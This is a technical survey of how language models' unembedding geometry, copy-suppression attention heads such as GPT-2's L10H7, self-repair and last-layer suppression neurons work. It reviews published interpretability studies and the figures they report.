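*Representational Capacity* describes which tokens have similar vectors in embedding matrices. Variants of a word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", form clusters, and some tokens are the nearest neighbour of ten or more others. Tokens related only in meaning, such as "cat" and "dog", are less similar. In a tied model, W_U has the same clusters. GPT-2's vectors also form two broader groups, one for tokens that begin with a space and one for tokens that do not. A layer that writes along the direction between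 these two groups would shift probability between starting a new word and continuing the current one.

The unembedding vectors also differ in length. A longer vector makes its token's logit rise or fall more for a given change in the final vector. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) describes a 2020 finding that length can affect the logits so much that the angles hardly matter.

In GPT-2, common tokens tend to have shorter vectors than rare ones. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, found the same in tied models they trained with GPT-2's architecture, where the correlation between a token's frequency and the length of its vector ranged from −0.47 to −0.66. Coordinate 138 of GPT-2's embedding vectors also tends to be higher for common tokens. The normalization before many of the MLPs amplifies this coordinate, which suggests that the layers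 use it.

### Why token vectors crowd into a narrow cone

In 2019, Jun Gao and colleagues reported that transformers' token vectors lie in a narrow cone, so most point in roughly the same direction. They called this the representation degeneration problem. According to *The Shape of Learning* (2023), they found it particularly in tied models.

Biś and colleagues showed in 2021 that most of the crowding comes from one shared offset. The vectors spread out almost evenly around their mean. A shared offset raises cosine similarities without making tokens harder to separate. Adding (0, 10, 0) to every vector in the three-token example raises the cosine similarity of A and B from 0 to 0.98, but leaves w_A − w_B and every prediction unchanged.

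An early explanation for the offset was that each training step moves the correct token's vector towards the final vector y and all the others away from it. Rare tokens are almost never correct, so their vectors would drift away together. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk showed that this explanation is incomplete. In Press and Wolf's argument for tying, the gradient for each token v is (p(v) − c_v) y. These gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary because the p(v) and the c_v each sum to 1, so plain gradient descent would not move the mean vector.

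Most developers instead train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that, for token vectors, this average is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. Adam therefore enlarges the updates of rare tokens more than those of common tokens, so the updates no longer cancel and their mean vector moves.

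Their variant, Coupled Adam, uses one average for the whole vocabulary. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, it reduced the length of the mean vector from 82% to 3% of the average vector length, and the loss from 3.03 to 2.97. It also changed the correlation between token frequency and vector length from −0.66 to 0.77. With 760 million parameters and 5 billion tokens, however, the loss was slightly higher with Coupled Adam (2.86) than without it (2.85). Short vectors for common tokens therefore seem to result from the optimizer and not to be necessary for good prediction.

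The unembedding matrices of untied models also develop the offset. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) trained tied and untied models with up to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates. In untied models with ordinary training, the mean unembedding vector grew large at high learning rates. The average logit is the dot product of this mean with y, so it can grow too.

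Adding the same number to every logit has no effect in exact arithmetic, but it can change the probabilities when a computer rounds the logits. Suppose one logit is 128.5 and ten others are 128, so the first token should have a probability of 0.142. The 16-bit format used in the experiments represents only whole numbers in this range, so it can round 128.5 to 128, which lowers the probability to 0.091. Errors like this can make training diverge. Stollenwerk and colleagues subtracted the mean from every unembedding vector after each training step, which leaves the probabilities and gradients unchanged in exact arithmetic. In the largest untied model, the loss then exceeded the best loss by an average of 0.06 across the seven learning rates, down from 0.41. Limiting the size of the logits directly worked about as well, with an average excess of 0.07.

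*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) cites several studies in which reducing crowding improved predictions and several in which it had no effect or did harm. These mixed results are not surprising if much of the crowding is a shared offset, since removing the offset need not change what a model can predict.

### Two classes of models

*Representational Capacity* measures crowding among the input embedding vectors of dozens of released models. For each model, it computes the cosine similarity between every pair of vectors and defines ε as the mean plus two standard deviations. This value is meant to separate chance overlap from meaningful similarity. The models fall into two classes, one with ε above 0.2 and one with ε below 0.1. Nearly all models in the class above 0.2 are tied, but tying does not fully explain the split.

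| Model | Width d | Embeddings | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | Tied | 0.282 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2,048 | Untied | 0.063 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2,560 | Tied | 0.208 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | Untied | 0.060 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | Tied | 0.398 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4,608 | Tied | 0.090 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2,880 | Untied | 0.281 |

Width cannot be the whole explanation either, since Llama 3.2 1B and TinyLlama have the same width and very different values.

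The comparison gives limited evidence about W_U because ε describes the embedding, and only tied models use the same matrix for the unembedding. In untied models, the similarities among unembedding vectors differ noticeably from those among embedding vectors, and the experiments by Stollenwerk and colleagues show that the unembedding vectors can develop an offset of their own. ε also includes any shared offset in its measure of crowding. In the crowded class the average similarity is typically between 0.1 and 0.9, which an offset alone could produce. Subtracting the mean vector before computing ε would show how much crowding remains that could affect predictions.

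*Representational Capacity* estimates how many directions fit into a model's residual stream if no two may overlap by more than ε. For Llama 2 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a standard formula for random vectors gives about 277. Optimized vectors can pack more tightly, and a formula fitted to them gives about 40 million. A simpler formula fitted to the same data gives about 2 billion, so these figures are very rough. They also depend heavily on ε. At a width of 8,192, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.09 multiplies the estimate by almost a million. For the crowded class, the formula gives numbers too large to be meaningful.

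### Directions that the unembedding almost ignores

Even without the offset, W_U responds much more strongly to some directions than to others. Singular value decomposition measures this by writing the effect of δ on the logits as

W_U δ = sum over i of s_i (v_i · δ) u_i

The v_i are d perpendicular directions in the residual stream, the u_i are perpendicular patterns of logit changes, and all have length 1. The singular values s_i are ordered from largest to smallest. Adding v_i to the residual stream changes the logits by a vector of length s_i.

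In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the singular values of GPT-2 small's W_U drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th of 768. They define the effective null space as the space spanned by the last k directions v_i, with k = 12 for GPT-2 small and k = 40, about 1% of the width, for Llama 2 7B. The boundary is a choice, since W_U does not map these directions exactly to zero.

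Training leaves a few directions in which a layer can write with almost no direct effect on the logits, although the shape of W_U does not require any, since the matrix has 65 times as many rows as columns in GPT-2 small. Some neurons in the last MLP write in these directions to change the model's confidence through the final normalization. In GPT-2, writing along the all-ones vector has no effect even through the normalization, because layer normalization removes that component before it computes σ.

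A large singular value does not guarantee a large effect on probabilities, because the logits may all move together. In GPT-2, the direction with the largest singular value is almost exactly that of the mean vector. If we subtract the mean from every row of W_U first, the calculation ignores shifts that all tokens share. The variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary is then

δᵀ Cov(w) δ

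where Cov(w) is the d by d covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Stolfo and colleagues use a similar variance to find neurons with little direct effect. It weights every token equally, so it is only a rough substitute for the probability-weighted variance that determines the KL divergence in a particular context.

### Reading weights as lists of tokens

The same multiplication can translate a model's weights into tokens. If m is the vector along which an MLP neuron writes, the largest entries of W_U m belong to the tokens whose logits the neuron raises most when its activation is positive. According to *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022), Geva and colleagues showed in 2022 that many of these vectors give interpretable lists of tokens. The paper extended the method to all of a transformer's weight matrices.

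Input weights need a different translation, because a neuron reads from the stream with a vector k, through the dot product k · x. To express this as a dot product between token scores, we can replace x by W_U x and k by

W_U (W_Uᵀ W_U)⁻¹ k

The two long vectors then have exactly the dot product k · x. Dar and colleagues used the simpler W_U k because people can read only the top entries of a vector, and the top entries of the exact version represented the whole vector poorly. The two versions agree up to scale if W_Uᵀ W_U is a multiple of the identity matrix. A large random matrix nearly meets this condition, but GPT-2's unembedding does not, because it has a strong mean direction and near-zero singular values.

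Dar and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 medium. When they fine-tuned a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the changes in its weights translated into words that express opinions about films. They also translated the weights of two BERT models trained from different random seeds and found that each layer of one closely matched the same layer of the other.

In a harder test, which they call stitching, they used the shared vocabulary to transfer weights from a fine-tuned sentiment classifier to a model that had only been pre-trained. With no further training, the combined model reached 70% accuracy (guessing would give 50%) in 30% of cases. This shows that the translation can preserve information that a model uses, but often fails.

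The method ignores biases and layer normalization. It also assumes that the output layer is a single matrix. This is true of GPT-2 but not of BERT, although the layers of the BERT models still matched. Like direct logit attribution, the method is less informative for early layers. In untied models, it is also unclear whether to translate an early layer's input weights with W_E or W_U.

A readable list is weak evidence by itself. Any vector has ten highest-scoring tokens, even one in the effective null space, where all the scores are tiny. Tokens with long unembedding vectors can also appear in the lists of many unrelated neurons. A list is more convincing if changing the neuron's activation changes the probabilities of the listed tokens as predicted.

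### A dot product that does not depend on the basis

Researchers often use cosine similarity to decide whether two directions represent related concepts. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, pointed out that a model's predictions do not determine these similarities. For any invertible matrix A and any vector b, we can replace

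w_v with A w_v + b, and y with (A⁻¹)ᵀ y

This shifts all logits within a context by the same amount but can change the angles between the unembedding vectors. In the three-token example, doubling the first coordinate of every unembedding vector and halving the first coordinate of y widens the angle between w_A and w_B from 90 to 127 degrees.

A real transformer allows less freedom than this because a general A would interfere with normalization. One hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that versions of this hypothesis differ in which representations they treat as the same.

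Park and colleagues proposed to choose the dot product by what it should mean. Two concepts are causally separable if a word can vary in one without varying in the other, as with English or French and male or female. A causal inner product makes the directions of any two such concepts perpendicular. To find one, they assumed that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated. This narrows the choice without settling it, and from the remaining candidates they picked the simplest:

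⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(w)⁻¹ b

Here a and b are differences between unembedding vectors, such as w_queen − w_king. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies the product across languages and gives an equivalent way to compute it, which is to whiten every unembedding vector by multiplying it by Cov(w)^(−1/2) and then take the ordinary dot product.

The formula also suggests how to change one concept and leave others alone. Writing along w_queen − w_king raises "queen" over "king" most per unit of length, but may also change the odds of "King" over "king". If g is the direction of the male-to-female concept among the unembedding vectors, the write should instead point along

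Cov(w)⁻¹ g

Its ordinary dot product with the direction of any separable concept is then zero, provided the assumption holds.

Park and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capitalization, gender and language pairs. For each concept, they averaged the vector differences between paired words such as "actor" and "actress". The differences for pairs left out of the average aligned with it much better than those for random word pairs did, for every concept except the one that links a thing to its part. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the new inner product, but related concepts, such as different verb forms, were not.

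They then added increasing multiples of the male-to-female write to the final vector after "Long live the". At first, the top prediction was "king" in lower case. At a strength of 0.2, "queen" ranked first and "king" fell to fifth, and at 0.3 "king" dropped out of the top five. The odds of capitalized "King" over lower-case "king" hardly changed. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the same write made "woman" the top prediction, with "queen" second.

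The ordinary dot product already made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, which surprised Park and colleagues. The new product did better mainly on a few concepts, such as the difference between common and rare synonyms. In Gemma 2B, which has tied embeddings, only the new product gave a sensible pattern. Park and colleagues suggest that tying may make the origin of the vectors meaningful. An uneven spread of the vectors around their mean is a more likely cause, because a shared offset cancels when we subtract one vector from another.

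However, finding that concepts are nearly perpendicular is weak evidence for the theory. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applied whitening to made-up categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", and they were nearly perpendicular too. So were concepts in an untrained, random unembedding matrix. "Joy" words were also uncorrelated with sadness instead of opposed to it. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, so most pairs will be nearly perpendicular whatever the model has learned. This does not explain the alignment of word pairs or the change from "king" to "queen", which are better evidence that the directions mean something.

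The "king" experiment changes y after the final normalization, but a layer writes before it. The difference could matter because Cov(w)⁻¹ greatly amplifies the directions in which the unembedding vectors vary least, including much of the effective null space. A layer that wrote along Cov(w)⁻¹ g would change the intended concept, but much of its output could only lengthen the stream, which would flatten the whole prediction after normalization.

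## Attention heads that suppress copied tokens

In the name task, GPT-2 small should continue "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three late heads copy "Mary" to the output. Wang and colleagues found two more heads, L10H7 and L11H10, which they called negative name movers. These also attend to "Mary" but write in the opposite direction, which lowers its logit. It was unclear why training would produce heads that make the right answer less likely. One early hypothesis, included in the circuit summary in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), was that they hedge against overconfident errors.

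If a text contains token A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head attends to B and raises its logit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) scored heads separately on where they attend and on whether they copy what they attend to. Some heads in large models attended to B as induction heads do, but lowered its logit. These became known as anti-induction heads.

McDougall and colleagues proposed that both kinds of head do the same thing, which they called copy suppression. They studied L10H7 on ordinary web text instead of a single task, and found that it usually lowers the logit of a token the model is about to repeat. Such a repeat is often a mistake on most text, although it is the right answer in the name task.

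### How L10H7 suppresses a token

Their standard example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". The mechanism has three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict "love", a word that already occurs in the text.
2. At the position of "and", L10H7 attends back to "love".
3. The head writes roughly the negative of the unembedding vector of "love", which lowers that token's logit.

If the head writes −c w_love, where c is a positive number, the logit of "love" falls by c|w_love|². The logit of any other token v changes by −c w_v · w_love, which is small if the two vectors are nearly perpendicular. The head therefore doesn't need any information about "war". Suppose that "love" has a probability of 0.5 before the head acts, "war" has 0.2 and all other tokens share 0.3. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged, the probabilities become 0.27,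 0.29 and 0.44. "War" now ranks above "love", and if "war" is the correct token, the loss falls from 1.61 to 1.23. If "love" is correct, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.31.

The head is most useful where the model would otherwise repeat a name or topic word too soon. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the model tends to predict "Adobe" again, but the next word is "passwords".

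To see how typical such cases are, McDougall and colleagues took the 5% of predictions on which L10H7 had the greatest effect. These accounted for half of the total reduction in loss that the head brings about. They counted a prediction as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- The logit lens, applied to the head's input, gave a token from the context among its ten top predictions.
- That token was one of the two to which the head attended most.
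- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

Of the predictions they sampled from this group, 80% met all three.

Most of L10H7's effect on the loss is direct. Cutting its direct path to the logits raised the average loss by about 0.010, while cutting its paths through later components raised it by 0.0016. About half of the indirect effect ran through L11H10, which also suppresses copied tokens. Without L10H7's output, L11H10's input still contains the full prediction of "love", so L11H10 suppresses a token that L10H7 has already suppressed.

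### Evidence from the weights

McDougall and colleagues computed L10H7's OV table with effective embeddings, W_U W_OV W_EE. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most when the head attended to it. By chance this would happen for about one token in 5,000. For 98.86%, the token was among the 5% (about 2,500 tokens) whose logits fell most.

The exceptions are mostly function words such as "of", "that" and "the". These common tokens have short unembedding vectors, so an output of a given size along those vectors has less effect on the tokens' logits.

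McDougall and colleagues collected pairs of positions from real text in which L10H7 gave the earlier token more than 10% of its attention. In 78.24% of these pairs, the earlier token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. The small drop from 84.70% is unsurprising because a position in real text also contains information about other tokens.

The QK table W_U W_QK W_EE uses unembedding vectors as queries and effective embeddings as keys. For 95.72% of tokens, the highest-scoring of all 50,257 keys was the token's own.

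Because GPT-2's embeddings are tied, a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token might produce a similar table. As a control, McDougall and colleagues also used effective embeddings as queries. The median rank of a token's match with itself was then about 60 to 80, compared with 1 for unembedding queries. The paper's text describes the control ranks as smaller, but its measurements show that they are larger. A rank of 60 or 80 is still far better than chance, so the head has some tendency to match current tokens, but it matches predicted tokens much better.

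The choice of keys also matters. With raw embedding vectors as keys and unembedding vectors as queries, the median rank worsened from 1 to 166. For the name-copying heads, no combination of queries and keys gave a median rank better than 561, so the pattern is not a general property of late heads.

### Deleting everything except copy suppression

These tables describe idealized inputs, and a head could pass both tests while also doing much else. McDougall and colleagues therefore ablated everything L10H7 does except copy suppression and measured how much of the head's effect remained.

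Let S be the token at an earlier position and r the vector that the head writes because it attends there. The ablation restricts the output in two ways. On the OV side, it keeps only the part of r that lies along the unembedding vector of S, and only if this part lowers the logit of S:

r becomes min(0, r · w_S) w_S / |w_S|²

On the QK side, the ablation ranks the tokens in the context by how strongly the logit lens predicts each as the next token. It keeps the contributions of the top 5% and replaces the rest with averages. In "All's fair in love and", the ablation keeps the contribution from "love", but only in one of 768 dimensions.

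Let π be the model's normal prediction, π_CS its prediction under this ablation, and π_MA its prediction when mean ablation removes the head's direct effect altogether. The score is

effect explained = 1 − average KL(π ‖ π_CS) / average KL(π ‖ π_MA)

A score of 100% would mean that the deleted parts made no difference, and 0% that keeping copy suppression was no better than removing the head. L10H7 scored 76.9% on OpenWebText. It scored 81.1% with only the OV restriction and 95.2% with only the QK restriction, so most of the missing effect comes from parts of the output that do not lie along the attended token's own unembedding vector. The score was higher, at 88.1%, for the 1% of predictions that changed most when the head was removed.

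The test behind the 95.2% is less demanding than it might seem, because the ablation selects which tokens may contribute but keeps the head's real attention weights for them. The result confirms that L10H7 acts mainly through tokens that the model already predicts, but it doesn't explain why the head attends strongly to one such token and weakly to another.

### How complete is the explanation?

McDougall and colleagues also scored the ablation by its effect on the loss and found that it preserved 82% of the head's average benefit. However, L10H7 raises the loss on almost as many predictions as it lowers it, and errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. When they used the absolute change in loss on each prediction instead, the score fell to 45%, although it was 73.3% for the 1% of predictions with the largest changes.

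Part of the gap between 76.9% and 45% arises because the two measures scale differently. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits, while the absolute change in loss grows roughly in proportion to it. If an ablation left errors in the logits half as large as those from deleting the head, it would score 75% by KL divergence but only about 50% by absolute loss. The 76.9% therefore suggests that the unexplained part of the head's output is typically about half as large as its whole effect, rather than a quarter.

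The two measures also differ on unlikely tokens. If the correct token has a very low probability, the head can noticeably change the loss on that token but barely affect the KL divergence. The ablation discards many such cases because it keeps only tokens that the model already predicts strongly.

Many other heads in the last three layers scored above 50% by KL divergence, though none scored as high as L10H7. A score of 50% requires the ablation to reduce the typical error by only about 30%, so heads with quite different functions may reach it. We should compare L10H7's 76.9% with the scores of these heads rather than with zero.

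McDougall and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether unembedding vectors alone determine where L10H7 attends. For each token in the context, they recalculated the head's attention score from only the part of the current residual stream that lies along that token's unembedding vector, and left the head's output circuit intact. This recovered just 25% of the head's effect, so part of the query remains unexplained.

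The failures often involved names. In the intact model, the head attended most to a capitalized word nine times as often as after the change. McDougall and colleagues then let each query include the unembedding vectors of related words and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. The score rose to 61% on text they had not used for fitting. Of 6,000 predictions, 57 still differed substantially from the intact model's, and in 39 of these the head attended most to a capitalized word. The researchers suspect that the method misses some predictions of names, and that the head isn't doing a separate task in these cases.

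The name task shows the same gap. L10H7 attends more to "Mary" than to "John" mainly because of the name-copying heads' output at the last position. When McDougall and colleagues split this output into a part along the unembedding vector of "Mary" and a part perpendicular to it, the perpendicular part contributed slightly more to the difference in attention. Adding more of the parallel part to the query still made L10H7 attend more to "Mary", so that part also has a causal role. No one has established what the perpendicular part represents. In general text, it tends to have a large influence in the same cases where the unembedding direction matters, which is some evidence against a second, unrelated function.

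**Suppression of related words.** L10H7 often suppresses a token related to the attended one more than the attended token itself. In 42% of the pairs from real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of these cases, the most suppressed token was a close variant that differed in capitalization, ending or leading space, or shared the same root. For example, the head suppresses "prison" after an earlier "prisons", and "wrapping" after "Wrap". Attention to a fragment can also suppress a whole word, such as "Berkeley" after "keley".

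Similar unembedding vectors do not fully explain this. The average cosine similarity between the attended token and the most suppressed variant was 0.52. If the head wrote exactly −w_S, a variant at this angle would lose more than S only if its vector were nearly twice as long as w_S. The head must therefore write partly in other directions. The OV side of the ablation keeps only the component along w_S, so it discards part of any extra suppression of variants, which may explain some of the loss on that side.

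### Why removing a copying head does less damage than expected

Copy suppression also helps explain self-repair, in which later components compensate when researchers remove an earlier one. Suppose the name-copying heads increase the logit of "Mary" relative to "John" by 3, and the suppressing heads then reduce this difference by 1. Removing the copying heads eliminates both the increase of 3 and the prediction that triggers suppression, so the difference falls by only 2, and no component has to detect the removal.

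McDougall and colleagues measured this by ablating the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small. For each later component c, let x_c be its direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation and y_c its contribution afterwards. The component's share of the self-repair is

(y_c − x_c) / sum over all later components i of (y_i − x_i)

L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39%. To check the cause, McDougall and colleagues replaced the name-copying heads' input to these two heads with the same heads' output on sentences with unrelated names. L10H7's preference for attending to "Mary" over "John" fell to 0.08, and L11H10's fell to less than 0.001. The suppressing heads therefore attend to the right name almost entirely because the earlier heads copied it.

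Much of the remaining self-repair comes from backup heads, which contribute little in a normal run but copy the right name when the usual heads are missing. They respond to the copying heads in the opposite way:

| Later head | Attention to a name after earlier heads copy it | Effect of attending to the name |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing head | Higher | Lowers its logit |
| Backup head | Lower | Raises its logit |

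This opposition is visible in the weights. McDougall and colleagues calculated how copying each of 141 names would affect a later head's attention to all 141. For the suppressing heads L10H7 and L11H10, the copied name had a median rank of 1. For the backup heads L10H2, L10H10 and L11H2, it ranked between 136th and 141st when the copying heads were in layer 9. Removing the copying heads thus makes suppressing heads attend less to "Mary" and backup heads attend more, and both changes raise the logit for "Mary".

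The backup heads do not seem to respond to the unembedding vector itself. When McDougall and colleagues removed the "Mary" direction from the copying heads' influence on the backup heads' queries, it had little effect on most of the backup heads. The link between predictions and unembedding directions therefore explains suppression better than it explains backup.

Self-repair also occurs outside the name task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of general text, using the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect. When many of the late heads were removed, later components partly compensated, but the logits still changed by a small, noticeable amount. Copy suppression's 39% share of self-repair applies only to the name task in GPT-2 small, and we cannot assume the same share for Pythia-1B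 on general text.

### Do these heads recall facts?

*Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) studied L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 using prompts that contain a false statement, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 usually repeats the false answer, "Google". Multiplying the two heads' attention to that word made GPT-2 give the true answer, "Apple", much more often. This doesn't establish that the heads help the model recall facts, because suppressing "Google" could have the same effect.

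Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reproduced the result and tested another explanation. The intact model gave the true answer to 412 of 10,000 prompts. Multiplying the heads' attention to the false word by 10 raised this to 5,274, while setting it to zero lowered it to 65. They then put the true statement in the prompt instead. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should not have reduced the share of true answers. But that share fell below 90% when they multiplied the attention by 5, and below 70% at 10.

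The heads therefore suppress repetition whether the repeated statement is true or false. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* by examining the logits. The heads that favoured the true answer did so by lowering the false answer's logit, leaving the true answer's largely unchanged.

The answer that replaces the false one as the model's top prediction depends on the alternatives. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the true answer was part of the subject's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". When Campregher and colleagues multiplied attention by 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others. Much of the apparent recall could therefore be copying from elsewhere in the prompt.

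Dotsinski and colleagues also rephrased the second sentence as a question, for example "What company developed iPhone?" This alone raised the share of true answers from 5% to 50%, though the two sets of prompts were not identical. Multiplying the attention by 5 on the question prompts reduced false answers from 2,171 to 175. True answers rose by only about 600, while more than 1,300 prompts now produced neither answer.

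These interventions push the heads well outside their normal range, since ordinary attention weights at a position sum to 1. They are good evidence about the direction the heads write in, but weaker evidence about how much the heads affect ordinary predictions.

### Suppressing heads in other models

The QK test also identifies suppressing heads in GPT-2 Medium, but not every negative head in that model lowers the logit of the right answer. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a head in layer 19 that lowers the logit of the repeated name, "John", which helps the model predict "Mary". The earlier heads that influence its queries are mostly different from those that influence the copying heads.

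Suppressing heads also help in the untied Pythia models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found them in the name-task circuits of models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both names are already strong predictions when the residual stream reaches these heads, and the heads lower the one that occurs more often. So the same basic mechanism can oppose the right answer in GPT-2 small and support it in Pythia, depending on what the earlier layers predict.

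Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, measured the strongest such head in three fully trained Pythia models. In each model, they chose the head for which replacing the output with an average most reduced the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one.

| Model | Head | Attention to the second "John" | Output's projection on "John" | Drop in logit difference without the head |
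|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | L8H9 | 0.93 | −6.22 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 410M | L12H12 | 0.34 | −2.10 | 1.76 |
| Pythia 1B | L11H0 | 0.53 | −7.27 | 1.59 |

Without these heads, the models still preferred the right name in 78%, 90% and 99% of cases respectively. The measurements show that the heads strongly suppress a name they attend to, but do not test whether a prediction of that name triggers the attention, which is the second step of McDougall and colleagues' account.

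McDougall and colleagues looked for the behaviour more widely by measuring how much each head suppressed the right name in the name task and how much it suppressed the next token in repeated random sequences. Among heads that did both, the two measures were strongly correlated, and L10H7 ranked highest on both. This supports the idea that negative name movers and anti-induction heads share a mechanism. The researchers found such heads in models up to the size of Pythia-6.9B.

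The evidence is weaker for larger and newer models. McDougall and colleagues found heads that suppress copied tokens on general text in Llama 2. The clearest examples were L26H28 in the 7-billion-parameter model and L30H24 in the 13-billion-parameter model, but these heads had much smaller direct effects than L10H7. In the name task, the Llama 2 heads did not divide into copying heads and opposing heads. Larger models may spread suppression over more heads or solve the task in another way. McDougall and colleagues did not trace the mechanism in these models as they had in GPT-2 small.

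Results were similarly weak for Llama 3.1 8B on false statements, where Dotsinski and colleagues found no small group of heads that largely controlled the outcome. Strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer raised that answer's share only from 15% to 22%. They chose these heads by their direct effect on the logits, so they could have missed heads that act through later layers.

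Two studies of negation show that attention can suppress answers in newer models for reasons other than repetition. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that attention layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B weaken the representation of Y when the text contains "not Y", though this played a smaller part than building a representation of the negated idea. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identified five heads in Gemma 3 12B that help suppress the original answer after a negation. Restoring these heads' outputs to their values without the negation reversed 21% of the model's shift in preference from the original answer toward the alternative, compared with 2% for random sets of heads from the same layers. In one of the five, L31H13, part of this effect came directly from attention to the answer's tokens, as copy suppression would require. But a change in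 the prompt's meaning triggered the effect, so the result does not show that the head responds to a predicted copy as L10H7 does.

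## Neurons that lower logits or flatten the prediction in the last layers

Copy-suppressing heads lower the logits of tokens that already occur in the text. Many neurons in the last MLPs also lower logits, but each acts on a fixed set of tokens, whatever the text contains. A much smaller group of neurons changes how confident the prediction is while hardly affecting the ranking of the tokens.

### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

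Multiplying a neuron's output vector m by W_U gives a profile of its direct effects on all the logits, per unit of activation. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, classified neurons by the shape of this profile:

- A prediction neuron raises the logits of a related set of tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged. One example raises whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.
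- A suppression neuron lowers the logits of such a set, for instance all tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- A partition neuron splits the vocabulary into two large groups and raises one while lowering the other. One example raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that do not.

Three statistics separate these shapes automatically. One is the variance of the profile. The other two use each entry z_v of the profile, the mean μ of all entries and their standard deviation s:

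skewness = average of ((z_v − μ) / s)³

excess kurtosis = average of ((z_v − μ) / s)⁴ − 3

As *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) explains, high kurtosis means that a neuron acts strongly on a few tokens and hardly at all on the rest, and the sign of the skewness shows whether it raises or lowers them. Subtracting 3 gives a normal distribution a kurtosis of zero. For GPT-2's vocabulary, three idealized neurons would have these values:

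| Effect of the neuron | Variance | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 100 logits by 1 | 0.002 | 22 | 498 |
| Lowers 100 logits by 1 | 0.002 | −22 | 498 |
| Raises half of all logits by 1 and lowers the other half by 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The classification assumes that activations are positive. This is nearly true of GPT-2 and Pythia, whose activation function never goes below about −0.17. The gated neurons in Llama models can have large activations of either sign, so the same neuron could raise the logits of a set of tokens in one context and lower them in another.

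### Suppression neurons are most common at the end

Gurnee and colleagues computed these statistics for every layer of five GPT-2 medium models that differ only in their random seed. Prediction neurons became increasingly common from about the middle of the network until the very end, where there was a sudden shift to a much larger number of suppression neurons. The pattern was very similar across the five seeds. It was also largely the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Those models have untied embeddings, so tying isn't the cause.

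Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, counted both kinds of neuron in 11 models: four GPT-2, four Pythia and three Microsoft Phi models. Prediction neurons were densest about 85% of the way through the layers, and suppression neurons were densest in the final layers. The Phi models had by far the most, with nearly 15% prediction neurons and 25% suppression neurons per layer, five to eight times the density in GPT-2.

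Lad and colleagues propose that models end with a stage of "residual sharpening", in which suppression neurons remove features and tokens that are no longer useful. As evidence, they note that logit-lens predictions keep moving towards the final prediction after prediction neurons become rarer, and in some models move faster. However, the entropy of these predictions sometimes rises in Pythia's last layers, which means they become flatter.

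A suppression neuron can sharpen or flatten the prediction, depending on which token's logit it lowers. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, lowering the second token's logit by 1 changes them to 0.74, 0.14 and 0.12, which sharpens the prediction. Lowering the first token's logit by 1 gives 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, which flattens the prediction and changes the top token. Lad and colleagues deleted and swapped whole layers but did not remove the suppression neurons alone, so their experiments do not show how much of the final change these neurons cause.

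Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress than when it does not. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years tends to be active just before a year. The researchers suggest that such a neuron responds when a year is plausible but not certain, and that combining several prediction and suppression neurons, whose errors are partly independent, gives a better estimate than any one of them.

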